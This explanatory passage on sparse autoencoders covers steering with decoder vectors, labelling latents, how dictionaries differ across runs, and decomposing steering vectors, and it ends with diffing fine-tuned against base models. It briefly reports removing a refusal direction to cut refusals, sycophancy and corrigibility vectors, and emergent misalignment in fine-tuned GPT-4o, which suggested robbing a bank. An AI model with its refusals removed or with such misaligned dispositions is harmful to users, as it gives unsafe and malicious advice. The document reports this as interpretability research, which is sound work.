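The encoder vector wᵢ determines whether a latent is active, and an active latent adds its decoder vector dᵢ to the reconstruction. Researchers therefore use the encoder vector for detection and the decoder vector for steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) justify this in *Steering LLMs?* by distinguishing measuring a feature from representing it.

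Steering with the encoder vector can change features other than the intended one. In the cat and happy example, the probe (1, −0.75) would make a good encoder vector for "cat", but it equals 1.56 times the cat direction minus 0.94 times the happy direction. Adding it to an activation would therefore strengthen "cat" but also weaken "happy" considerably. Adding the decoder vector, (1, 0), changes only "cat".

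In practice, a feature's encoder and decoder vectors may be similar. Lieberum and colleagues start each encoder vector as a copy of its decoder vector, then let the two diverge during training. Liu and Deng (*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, 2026) found that the vectors were still highly aligned in the resulting Gemma 2 SAEs.

They also compared each encoder vector with the model's input-token vectors to see which tokens tend to activate the latent. They compared each decoder vector with the model's final matrix to see which next tokens the latent makes more likely. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many latents matched a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none promoted a coherent group of output tokens. Late layers showed the opposite pattern. Knowing what activates a latent is therefore not enough to predict what steering with it will do.

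Unlike an ordinary probe, the encoder also has a threshold. A dot product gives a non-zero number for almost every token, including those where the feature is absent. An SAE sets most of these numbers to zero, token by token, before any averaging.

### Three features in two dimensions

A small invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a model stores three features in two dimensions, as unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

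f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), f₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Let f₁ represent legal language, f₂ praise for the user and f₃ cooking, with at most one active on any token. Fine-tuning makes f₂ active at strength 2 on 30% of tokens and f₃ active at strength 2 on another 30%. No feature was active on any of these tokens before, and the remaining 40% don't change. The mean difference between the models is

δ = 0.3 × 2f₂ + 0.3 × 2f₃ = 0.6(f₂ + f₃) = (−0.6, 0) = −0.6f₁.

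Fine-tuning did not change f₁, but δ points exactly away from the direction for legal language. A researcher who compares δ with the known directions would naturally but wrongly conclude that fine-tuning made the model use less legal language.

An SAE with encoder rows f₁, f₂ and f₃, zero offsets and a ReLU maps the activation 2f₂ to the code (0, 2, 0). The dot products of 2f₂ with the three rows are −1, 2 and −1, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero.

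| Tokens | Change in activation | Change in dot product with f₁ | Change in SAE code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2f₂ = (−1, √3) | −1 | (0, 2, 0) |
| 30% | 2f₃ = (−1, −√3) | −1 | (0, 0, 2) |
| 40% | None | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Average | (−0.6, 0) | −0.6 | (0, 0.6, 0.6) |

The average code shows that praise and cooking increased and that legal language did not change. The dot products of δ with f₁, f₂ and f₃ could not have shown this. They are −0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, and a real reduction of 0.6 in legal language would give the same three values. Once the activations have been averaged, no dot product can distinguish the two cases.

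Steering with δ would not reveal the mistake. Adding αδ at a token with no active feature gives the activation (−0.6α, 0), which the encoder maps to (0, 0.3α, 0.3α). The praise and cooking features become equally active, so the steered model shows both new behaviours and the experiment appears to succeed. However, the steered model doesn't exactly match the fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning never made both features active on the same token.

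The SAE in this example already has the right rows, but the sparsity penalty gives training a reason to find them. With f₂ in the dictionary, the activation 2f₂ needs one entry of 2. With the coordinate axes and their negatives in the dictionary instead, it needs two entries that add up to about 2.73, so the L1 penalty is higher. (Most SAEs need separate latents for a direction and its opposite because their entries can't be negative. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explores a design that could combine them.)

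Real activations are harder to decompose because features can interfere with each other. If praise and cooking were both active at strength 2, interference would reduce each reading to 1. An SAE can also only learn a direction that appears often enough in its training data.

### How latents get labels

A trained SAE has thousands of latents, identified only by number. Researchers usually label a latent by running the SAE over a large body of text, collecting the passages where the latent has its highest values, and asking a person or a language model what those passages have in common. They check the resulting description by having a language model use it to predict where the latent will be active in new passages.

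Templeton and colleagues examined four easily interpretable latents. For each one, Claude 3 Opus rated how well the text matched the proposed description at about 1,000 points where the latent was active. The match was consistently good at high activation values and looser at low ones. For example, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge was also weakly active for similar bridges and other tourist attractions. The researchers found it much harder to measure whether a latent is active whenever its concept appears. A label that describes the text where a latent is active quite well may therefore still be a poor guide to the text where the latent is inactive.

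Labels that are too broad can also get high automated scores. Gao and colleagues discuss a case from earlier work in which a unit was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covered every use of "stop" got a high score because it included all the correct cases and the false ones barely lowered the score. They expect this problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their latents become more specific.

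Jørgensen and Hansen start instead from labelled text, using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they calculate the share of a post's tokens on which it is active, and test how well a high share predicts each tag. Their score falls if the latent misses many posts with the tag or responds to many posts without it. They also discard latents that seem to have little effect on the model's output. The method can only assign labels that already exist as tags, so it loses some of the SAE's ability to suggest unexpected concepts.

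Even an accurate label of this kind describes a correlation between a latent and some text. Liu and Deng tested for a more direct link to meaning by checking whether each latent's decoder vector promotes a coherent group of tokens. On average, about a quarter of the latents in a layer of Gemma 2 passed. That share depends on cut-offs the researchers chose, so the other three-quarters aren't necessarily meaningless. Some may affect how later layers direct attention, for example, which a list of promoted tokens can't show. Liu and Deng also paired latents that passed with comparable ones that failed. As expected, in 88% to 100% of pairs, removing the passing latent from an activation changed the score of that latent's main associated token more than removing the failing one did.

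### Steering by clamping a latent

To find out what a latent does, researchers often clamp it, which means fixing its entry in the code at a chosen value c while the model runs. The SAE's reconstruction is imperfect, so replacing the activation with x̂ would change the model's behaviour even without any steering. Templeton and colleagues avoid this by first calculating the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂. They then change entry i of the code from zᵢ to c, run the decoder and add e back. Everything except the chosen latent's contribution cancels, leaving

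x′ = x + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ.

Clamping is thus ordinary steering along the decoder vector, except that the strength varies from token to token and is zero when the latent already has the value c.

When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its observed maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a latent for code errors to a high value made the model produce an error message for a program with no bug. Most of the interesting effects required values outside the range that a latent takes on ordinary text. At about 100 times the observed maximum, the output typically became nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

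The researchers also compared clamping with the difference in means for seven concepts, which they chose because clamping had worked on them. The difference in means steered successfully for two and failed for five, including flattery. But the researchers calculated each difference from only one or two positive and negative examples, and they note that simpler methods might match or beat SAE latents with more data. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a difference in means from 72 pairs of answers steers.

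### Listing a steering vector's side effects

An SAE can also help with vectors that did not come from it. A team that steers with a flattery vector may notice that the answers also get longer, but it could easily miss a change it wasn't looking for. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, propose a way to list such changes. They generate text with and without the steering vector, run both sets of text through the model and its SAE, and subtract the average codes:

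y = average z on steered text − average z on unsteered text.

Each entry of y shows how much more or less active one latent is in the steered text. The entries therefore reflect what the steered model writes, rather than the immediate effect of the vector on the model's activations.

In Gemma 2 2B, Chalnev and colleagues applied this to every decoder vector of an SAE with 16,384 latents. One latent is active on the name of a month when it follows a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with its decoder vector did not produce more months. The largest increases were in these latents:

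| Increase in average value | What the latent responds to |
|---|---|
| 4.58 | No clear pattern; active on 45% of tokens |
| 1.38 | The number two |
| 1.31 | A space before a number |
| 0.98 | The last digit of a year |
| 0.98 | The third digit of a year such as 2015 |

The latent detects months, but its decoder vector makes the model write years, which often follow months. Someone relying on the label would have predicted the wrong effect. The first row also shows a limitation, because nobody could interpret the latent with the largest measured change.

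Chalnev and colleagues then used these measurements to design better steering vectors, a method they call SAE-Targeted Steering. They measured the effects of 50,000 steering vectors, each scaled to raise the model's prediction loss by the same amount, and fitted a linear formula, ŷ = vM + b, that predicts the effects of any vector v. Column Mⱼ shows which direction most increases latent j. The offset b captures changes that tend to occur whatever the vector. To target latent j, they use

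s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖,

rescaled to length 1. The second term counteracts the common changes.

The researchers compared three methods on nine topics, including weddings, London and anger. GPT-4o mini rated whether the text matched the topic and whether it was coherent, and multiplying the two ratings gave a score between 0 and 1. The table gives the average score at the best strength for each topic.

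| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| SAE decoder vector | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| SAE-Targeted Steering | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The targeted vectors had the best average score in both models. Much of their lead in the smaller model came from two topics, London and weddings, and in the larger model the difference in means did better on four of the nine topics. The plain decoder vectors did worst on average. As the example of the months also suggests, a latent that detects a topic may not work well for producing it. Chalnev and colleagues tested only base models and mostly simple topics, so the scores don't show how well the method would control a trait such as flattery in a chat model.

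A team can use the list of side effects without adopting the rest of the method. It could apply the measurement to its difference-in-means vector and look for latents unrelated to flattery. An empty list would not prove that the vector has no side effects, because the measurement misses any change for which the SAE has no latent.

### What the SAE leaves out

SAEs discard part of every activation. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, using fewer than 300 active latents per token on average. Any change that fine-tuning made to the unexplained part stays in the error term e, and no latent will show it.

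The loss appears more serious on some measures than on others. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents. On a scale where 0% means setting the activations to zero and 100% means leaving them unchanged, the SAE scored 98.2%. But setting a whole layer to zero does so much damage that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. By another measure, the replacement made GPT-4's predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Lieberum and colleagues found larger losses in the residual stream than in the outputs of individual blocks, probably because later layers receive all their input through the residual stream.

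Some latents are also useless because they stay inactive. A latent that never passes its threshold gets no ordinary training signal, so it can remain inactive permanently. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in their SAE with one million latents, 35% in the one with four million and 65% in the one with 34 million. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by starting each encoder vector as a copy of its decoder vector and by training dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

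The training text affects which concepts the working latents represent. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. Concepts usually had a latent only if they appeared often in the text. The researchers estimate that an SAE would need about a billion working latents to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. They couldn't tell whether the SAE's training text or the language model's mattered more, because the two were very similar. A larger SAE may also split one latent into several, and a second training run may learn a different set of latents.

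This is a problem for studying fine-tuning, which often introduces behaviour that is rare in general text. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text that contained no conversations in the format Claude uses. Some of the latents still responded to that format, so an SAE can work on kinds of text it wasn't trained on. A concept without its own latent may also be recoverable from a combination of latents. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. A researcher who searches the labels for a suspected trait and finds nothing therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't represent it.

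## Whether a learned dictionary is the model's feature basis

Researchers often call an SAE's dictionary the model's feature basis, expressing the hope that its latents match the model's features one for one. The phrase combines a term from linear algebra with a claim about how the model works. Fine-tuning that raises the values of 40 latents has strengthened 40 features only if this match holds. Another SAE trained on the same activations might show 25 changed latents with different labels.

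### Bases and overcomplete dictionaries

A basis of an n-dimensional space is a set of vectors that span the space, meaning every point is a weighted sum of them, and are independent, meaning none of them is a weighted sum of the others. A basis has exactly n vectors, and every point has exactly one set of weights, its coordinates, in that basis. For example, the cat direction (1, 0) and the happy direction (0.6, 0.8) form a basis of the plane. The activation (1.6, 0.8) is the sum of the two, and no other weights give the same point.

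An SAE's 16,384 decoder vectors in 2,304 dimensions can't be a basis in this sense, because at most 2,304 of them can be linearly independent. If they span the space, they form a frame, also known as an overcomplete dictionary, and coordinates are no longer unique. In the three-feature example, f₁ + f₂ + f₃ = 0, so adding the same number to all three weights doesn't change the activation. The activation 2f₂ has the code (0, 2, 0), but (1, 3, 1) and (−2, 0, −2) describe it equally well.

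Only one of these codes, (0, 2, 0), has a single non-zero entry, so it is the sparsest. In general, a code with at most k non-zero entries is unique if every set of 2k dictionary vectors is linearly independent. If a point had two such codes, their difference would give a weighted sum of at most 2k vectors, with non-zero weights, that equals zero. Linear independence makes this impossible. In the example, every pair of vectors is independent but all three together are not, so the guarantee covers only codes with one non-zero entry. If two non-zero entries are allowed, the point (−0.6, 0) can be written as either −0.6f₁ or 0.6f₂ + 0.6f₃.

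This condition concerns codes in a given dictionary. Finding the right dictionary is harder, and sometimes the data can't determine it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate two features that always occur together.

### Good descriptions and units of computation

A dictionary describes activations well if it reconstructs new ones accurately from sparse codes. A much stronger claim is that its vectors are the units the model computes with, meaning that earlier layers write along them and later layers read them.

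Good reconstruction is weak evidence that a learned dictionary is the model's feature basis. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from 5 million to 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, reconstructions from the smallest run preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as those from the largest. But only 2% of the smallest run's latents closely matched a latent from the largest run, and only 29% did for the run on 50 million tokens. Two dictionaries can therefore describe the same activations about equally well with few vectors in common.

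Readable labels don't show that a learned dictionary is the model's feature basis either. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Automatically written labels for their latents could still get high scores.

A direction found by averaging, such as the flattery vector, is a candidate for one element of the model's feature basis. Successful steering supports that candidate but gives no evidence about which other vectors belong in the basis. An activation's coordinate along a direction also depends on those other vectors. For example, the activation (1.6, 0.8) has a cat coordinate of 1 if the other basis vector is the happy direction, but 1.6 if it is (0, 1).

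### What changes with the size of the SAE

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) made the stronger claim testable. The paper defines a canonical set of units as one that is unique, complete and atomic. A complete set leaves out no features, and an atomic set has no units that break down into smaller ones.

Leask and colleagues tested completeness with SAE stitching, which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a latent improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If adding it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had the information, which is now included twice. In that case, the latent can replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead. Testing every combination would take too long, so for the SAEs they had trained on GPT-2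 Small, they treated a latent as new if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder vector in the smaller SAE.

By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were new compared with an SAE half its size. One responds to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE had similarities of only about 0.3. Where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's mean squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error was also higher on this text, but by only half as much.

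These results show that small SAEs are incomplete, but the latents they do learn could still be correct. The results on atomicity are a more serious problem. Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, as though training had combined them. Leask and colleagues explain this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, even though the six separate properties are more basic.

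To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to reconstruct each vector. A latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o mini received only the descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

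The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the Einstein latent may also contain something specific to Einstein. Still, the decomposition shows that large SAEs learn many latents that aren't atomic. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete list of atomic features, and advise researchers to try several sizes for a given task. They are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all. Their experiments covered two language models, and their SAEs were all smaller than the largest ones trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

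### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace a broad latent in a small one. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, it split into a latent for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. If fine-tuning taught a model to write more base64, this would appear as one change in the small SAE and three in the larger one.

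Feature absorption is harder to spot, because the broad latent remains but stops responding to some of its cases. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, cite work by Chanin and colleagues (2024) on a latent for words that start with L, which appears alongside a latent for "lion". Both ought to be active on "lion". But the SAE can save an entry by adding the direction for the letter to the decoder vector for the animal:

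1·a_L + 1·a_lion = 1·(a_L + a_lion).

The L latent then stays at zero on "lion", although the model still represents the first letter. The latent's label looks right on almost every passage where it is active, so the usual way of labelling latents won't reveal the gap. The same thing could happen to a flattery latent in an SAE that has a separate latent for praising poems. The team would see flattery everywhere except in conversations about poetry, and might conclude that fine-tuning had not affected those conversations.

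### Two training runs with different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose tested uniqueness more directly. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. Because latents have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose matched them across SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared only if both runs matched it to the same latent with a similarity above 0.7.

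Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. The threshold for a match was a cosine similarity of 0.7, which isn't especially strict because it corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions have similarities close to zero, so a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but the two vectors aren't necessarily the same.

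Many latents without a close match in the other run had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1, but the latent it was paired with in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and an unrelated label. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a given run appeared in none of the other eight. They conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but does not provide a universal list of the model's features.

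The overlap between SAEs started from different seeds depends on how researchers train them. Larger SAEs shared a smaller proportion of their latents, while longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs. Google DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that all Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same seed, so a latent shared by two of them is weaker evidence than one shared by independently started runs.

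### When features don't fit a dictionary

Better training might fix some of these problems, but a thought experiment that circulates among interpretability researchers suggests that a model's features might not form a dictionary at all. Suppose that a model represents a thousand animals in a 50-dimensional part of its activation space, and that the dimensions correspond to attributes such as size and furriness. "Elephant" is both a particular combination of attributes and a direction of its own. Some later parts of the model read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read the furriness direction to predict whether an animal of any species will bother someone with allergies.

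The model uses both the animals and the attributes, so both could be considered its features. But the activation for an elephant is the elephant vector, which is also the weighted sum of its attribute vectors. If a dictionary includes both at full strength, the reconstruction is twice as long as the activation. Halving all the values corrects the length, but then the elephant latent has only half the value the model uses. Leaving out one kind of feature doesn't help much. With only animals in the dictionary, the allergy prediction seems to depend on up to a thousand latents, and with only attributes, every fact about elephants seems to depend on 50.

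Some researchers reply that only the attributes are basic, because this model can't represent an elephant separately from its attributes. The disagreement is about whether a feature is something that can vary independently in the activations or something that later layers use. An SAE trains only on activations, so its dictionary can't show which definition is right.

Other features may need more than one dimension. Leask and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues (2024) found a group of SAE latents in GPT-2 whose combined reconstructions arrange the days of the week in a circle. Each day corresponds to a position around the circle, which a single direction can't represent.

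Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved shapes, which they call manifolds, for weekdays, ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. To test whether the model uses these shapes, they moved activations gradually along them, for example from the centre of the "Wednesday" activations to that of the "Thursday" activations. The model's predictions changed smoothly, which suggests that later layers use these positions.

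An SAE could represent a weekday circle with a small group of latents whose decoder vectors span the plane of the circle, or with local latents, such as one for each day. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on Llama's activations and found a mixture of the two. Reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than the manifold had dimensions, and the latents overlapped. Among the latents representing years, some were active on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade.

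This could explain some of the differences between training runs, because there are many ways to divide a circle into overlapping pieces. It could also explain why steering with a single latent often works badly. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. If we try to change a Wednesday activation to Thursday by adding the Thursday vector, the result points midway between the two days and lies 1.8 units from the centre, well outside the circle and possibly unlike anything the model normally produces.

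Bhalla and colleagues therefore recommend studying groups of latents. They fitted a statistical model of which latents tend to be active together or exclude each other. In a test on colours, days and temperatures, the model recovered the right groups, but comparing the directions of decoder vectors did not. They still consider this approach an unreliable workaround, because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

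### Latents that recur

A dictionary can be useful without being unique. If a team wants to know whether its model has learned to flatter users, any latent that tracks flattery will help, even if another training run would have divided the concept differently. The team only has to avoid conclusions that depend on how the dictionary divides concepts, such as inferring from two changed latents that fine-tuning changed two separate mechanisms.

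A team could also rely mainly on the latents that reappear across SAEs trained with different seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About half the latents were stable and a tenth were unstable.

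Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio that roughly compensated for how often each kind was active. The labels of stable latents also tended to describe phrases, grammar and broader meanings, while those of unstable latents more often described fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. The share of stable latents was much smaller in the copy of GPT-2 with random weights, so stability can reveal a problem that label scores miss.

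Stability varies with the type of SAE. The table compares four types at similar levels of sparsity.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

The oldest type of SAE gives the most repeatable latents but the poorest reconstruction. More training doesn't remove the instability, since about 8% of latents in the TopK SAE were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. These results look better than the 30% overlap Paulo and Belrose found for Llama 3 8B, but they used SAEs eight times as large on a much bigger model and required the encoder vectors to match as well.

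Even the unstable latents aren't pure noise, since together they occupied much the same part of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had unrelated directions and another 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also found the plane, but divided it differently each time, so the latents for the other 20 features reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. We would expect a weekday circle to behave this way, but the result doesn't prove that every unstable latent in GPT-2 has the same cause.

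Checking for stability is therefore worthwhile, but discarding every unstable latent after fine-tuning could remove those that represent newly learned behaviour. Such behaviour may be rare, and the unstable latents were active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. A stable latent also isn't necessarily one of the model's own units, because the sparsity penalty may favour a combination such as "blue square" in every run.

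### The case for a true dictionary

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the more ambitious idea that a true dictionary exists and that larger SAEs recover more and more of it. They assume that each activation is an exact sum of at most K feature vectors, that a stronger form of the independence condition holds on sets of 2K vectors, and that every combination of K features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that any other dictionary that meets the same independence condition and describes every activation exactly must have more vectors or use more entries for some activations. It can't use fewer than K entries per activation. If it has the same number of vectors, some activations need more than K entries, and if it has fewer vectors, some need at least 2K.

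Leask and colleagues' example of colours and shapes doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes that features vary in strength. If "blue" can be faint while "square" is strong, one blue-square latent can't reconstruct every blue square, so the SAE needs separate latents for colours and shapes. Real features often depend on one another, however, as when every "lion" starts with L. For such pairs, Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result. Large enough SAEs should detect when the general and the specific feature are each active, but their decoder vectors needn't be unique, so the best vector for steering remains undetermined.

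The theory predicts that the most common features will still appear in larger SAEs. Peng and colleagues tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the latents in a 4,096-latent SAE had a match in each of the five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents, whereas principal component analysis, a standard way of finding directions of high variance, gave a median overlap of 1%.

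They also saw one split reverse as the SAE grew. A latent for words starting with "a" became less accurate, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller SAEs more active latents. This suggests that splitting may come largely from forcing codes to be too sparse, and a team can adjust the sparsity.

The persistence of common latents is compatible with the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found, because a larger SAE adds many rare latents, which can differ between runs while the common ones stay much the same. But Peng and colleagues didn't test a model that generates text, and embedding models may have simpler representations than the middle layers of a chat model.

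Even a unique sparse dictionary might not contain all the units the model computes with. Suppose each activation in the animal thought experiment represents just one animal. A dictionary of a thousand animals then needs only one entry per activation, so it would count as the true dictionary under the theorem. But the model would still predict allergies from the furriness direction, which wouldn't be in the dictionary.

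### Why a steering vector can't simply go through the encoder

Although a dictionary may not contain the model's own units, it can still help to describe a steering vector. For a difference in means v, running the SAE on both sets of activations and subtracting the averages gives

v = Σᵢ (z̄ᵢ⁺ − z̄ᵢ⁻) dᵢ + (ē⁺ − ē⁻),

where z̄ᵢ⁺ and z̄ᵢ⁻ are the average values of latent i on the positive and negative sets, dᵢ is its decoder vector, and ē⁺ and ē⁻ are the average reconstruction errors. The decoder's constant offset cancels. A latent has a negative weight if it is more active on the negative set. For the flattery vector, such a latent might represent blunt criticism.

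Putting v itself into the encoder and reading off the active latents gives misleading results, though it is simpler. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) investigated why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They computed a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts and passed it through a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 14 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

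Their main check was to encode a vector of zeros as well, which contains no information at all:

| Latent | Value for the corrigibility vector | Value for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Anyone who used these latents' labels to interpret the steering vector would be interpreting the encoder's offsets instead. An SAE trains on whole activations. Steering vectors are outside that training distribution and much shorter, so the offsets outweigh them. Making the vector longer doesn't fix this, because ordinary activations have some components that are nearly the same for every text. Suppose all activations have a value of about −90 along some encoder vector. The encoder learns an offset of +90, which brings the total to about zero. Subtracting one set of activations from another removes the −90,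 but the encoder still adds 90, so the latent wrongly appears active at 90.

Negative weights cause a separate problem because an SAE's code can't contain negative values. Of the latents active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative set. The encoder sets these latents to zero, so about half of the relevant latents appear to be absent from the steering vector.

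When the encoder leaves out a negative weight, it can also wrongly give a different latent a positive one. Latent 14004 was active mainly on the negative prompts, so the steering vector pointed away from it. Latent 3517 was rarely active on either set of prompts, but its direction is nearly opposite to that of latent 14004, with a cosine similarity of −0.82. The encoder therefore gave 3517 a positive weight, although the more natural reading is that the vector weakened 14004.

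The three-feature example shows this effect without any offsets. Suppose a team wants less legal language and steers with −0.6f₁, or (−0.6, 0). The encoder keeps only the positive readings and gives the code (0, 0.3, 0.3). A reader would interpret this as more praise and more cooking, with no sign of legal language, the only thing the team wanted to change. The decoder turns the code into (−0.3, 0), which is half as long as the original vector.

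### Sparse optimisation and subtracting codes

One alternative, gradient pursuit, keeps the SAE's decoder vectors but replaces its encoder with a search for a few weights that reconstruct v. Mayne and colleagues discuss this method, which Smith and colleagues (2024) had applied to SAEs. The search starts with no latents, leaving all of v unexplained. At each step, it adds the latent whose decoder vector has the largest dot product with the unexplained part. It then adjusts the weights of all the chosen latents, moving them in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest and stopping where the error is lowest along that direction. The search ends after a chosen number of latents.

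Gradient pursuit doesn't use the encoder's offsets, so a zero vector stays zero, but negative weights are still a problem. If the search allows them, it gives −0.6f₁ for (−0.6, 0), using one latent with no error. If it requires positive weights, it gives 0.6f₂ + 0.6f₃, also with no error. Choosing the answer with fewer latents would give −0.6f₁. That would be right for the team that wanted less legal language, but wrong for the earlier fine-tuned model, which had gained praise and cooking instead. The vector is the same in both cases, so we can't distinguish them by decomposing it alone.

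Distinguishing them requires the original activations. Mayne and colleagues suggest, but did not test, encoding the positive and negative examples separately and then subtracting the codes, as in the formula for v above. The SAE then receives only the kind of activations it was trained on, and the differences can be negative. A real decrease in legal language gives the first latent a negative weight, and an increase in praise and cooking gives the other two positive weights. However, each comparison includes reconstruction errors from two sets of activations.

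Early experiments with such decompositions have had mixed results. Researchers used gradient pursuit to reconstruct a refusal direction in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, from two latents. In a small test, removing the reconstructed direction reduced refusals at least as well as removing the original. Subtracting the average codes for harmful and harmless prompts picked out the same two latents. The method worked less well on a vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Three latents reproduced its effect only weakly in Phi-3 Mini, and the researchers found no small combination that worked in the Gemma models they tried. A sycophancy vector could therefore steer well but have no short description in terms of latents, perhaps because it mixes many features or because the SAE has no good latent for sycophancy.

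## Reading a fine-tuned model with a dictionary trained on its base model

Encoding two sets of activations separately and subtracting their average codes works for comparing two models as well as two sets of prompts. A team that already has an SAE for the base model can therefore use it to compare that model with a fine-tuned one without training anything new.

### Encode, rank and steer

The team runs both models on the same prompts and passes both sets of activations through the same SAE. For each latent i, it then calculates

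Δᵢ = average zᵢ in the fine-tuned model − average zᵢ in the base model.

The team sorts the latents by Δᵢ to find those whose values rose most, then steers with their decoder vectors to see which ones affect behaviour. A latent is a plausible cause if adding its vector produces the behaviour in the base model and subtracting it reduces the behaviour in the fine-tuned one.

Ranking the latents takes little compute because each model processes the prompts only once. Steering takes far more, since testing each latent requires generating many answers and grading them. Researchers therefore test only the highest-ranked latents.

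### The toxic persona latent

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned each copy of the chat model on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or bad advice in one of eight fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. Every dataset produced emergent misalignment. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, for example, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Their misalignment score was the percentage of answers to 44 open-ended prompts that a grading model judged malicious, illegal or unethical.

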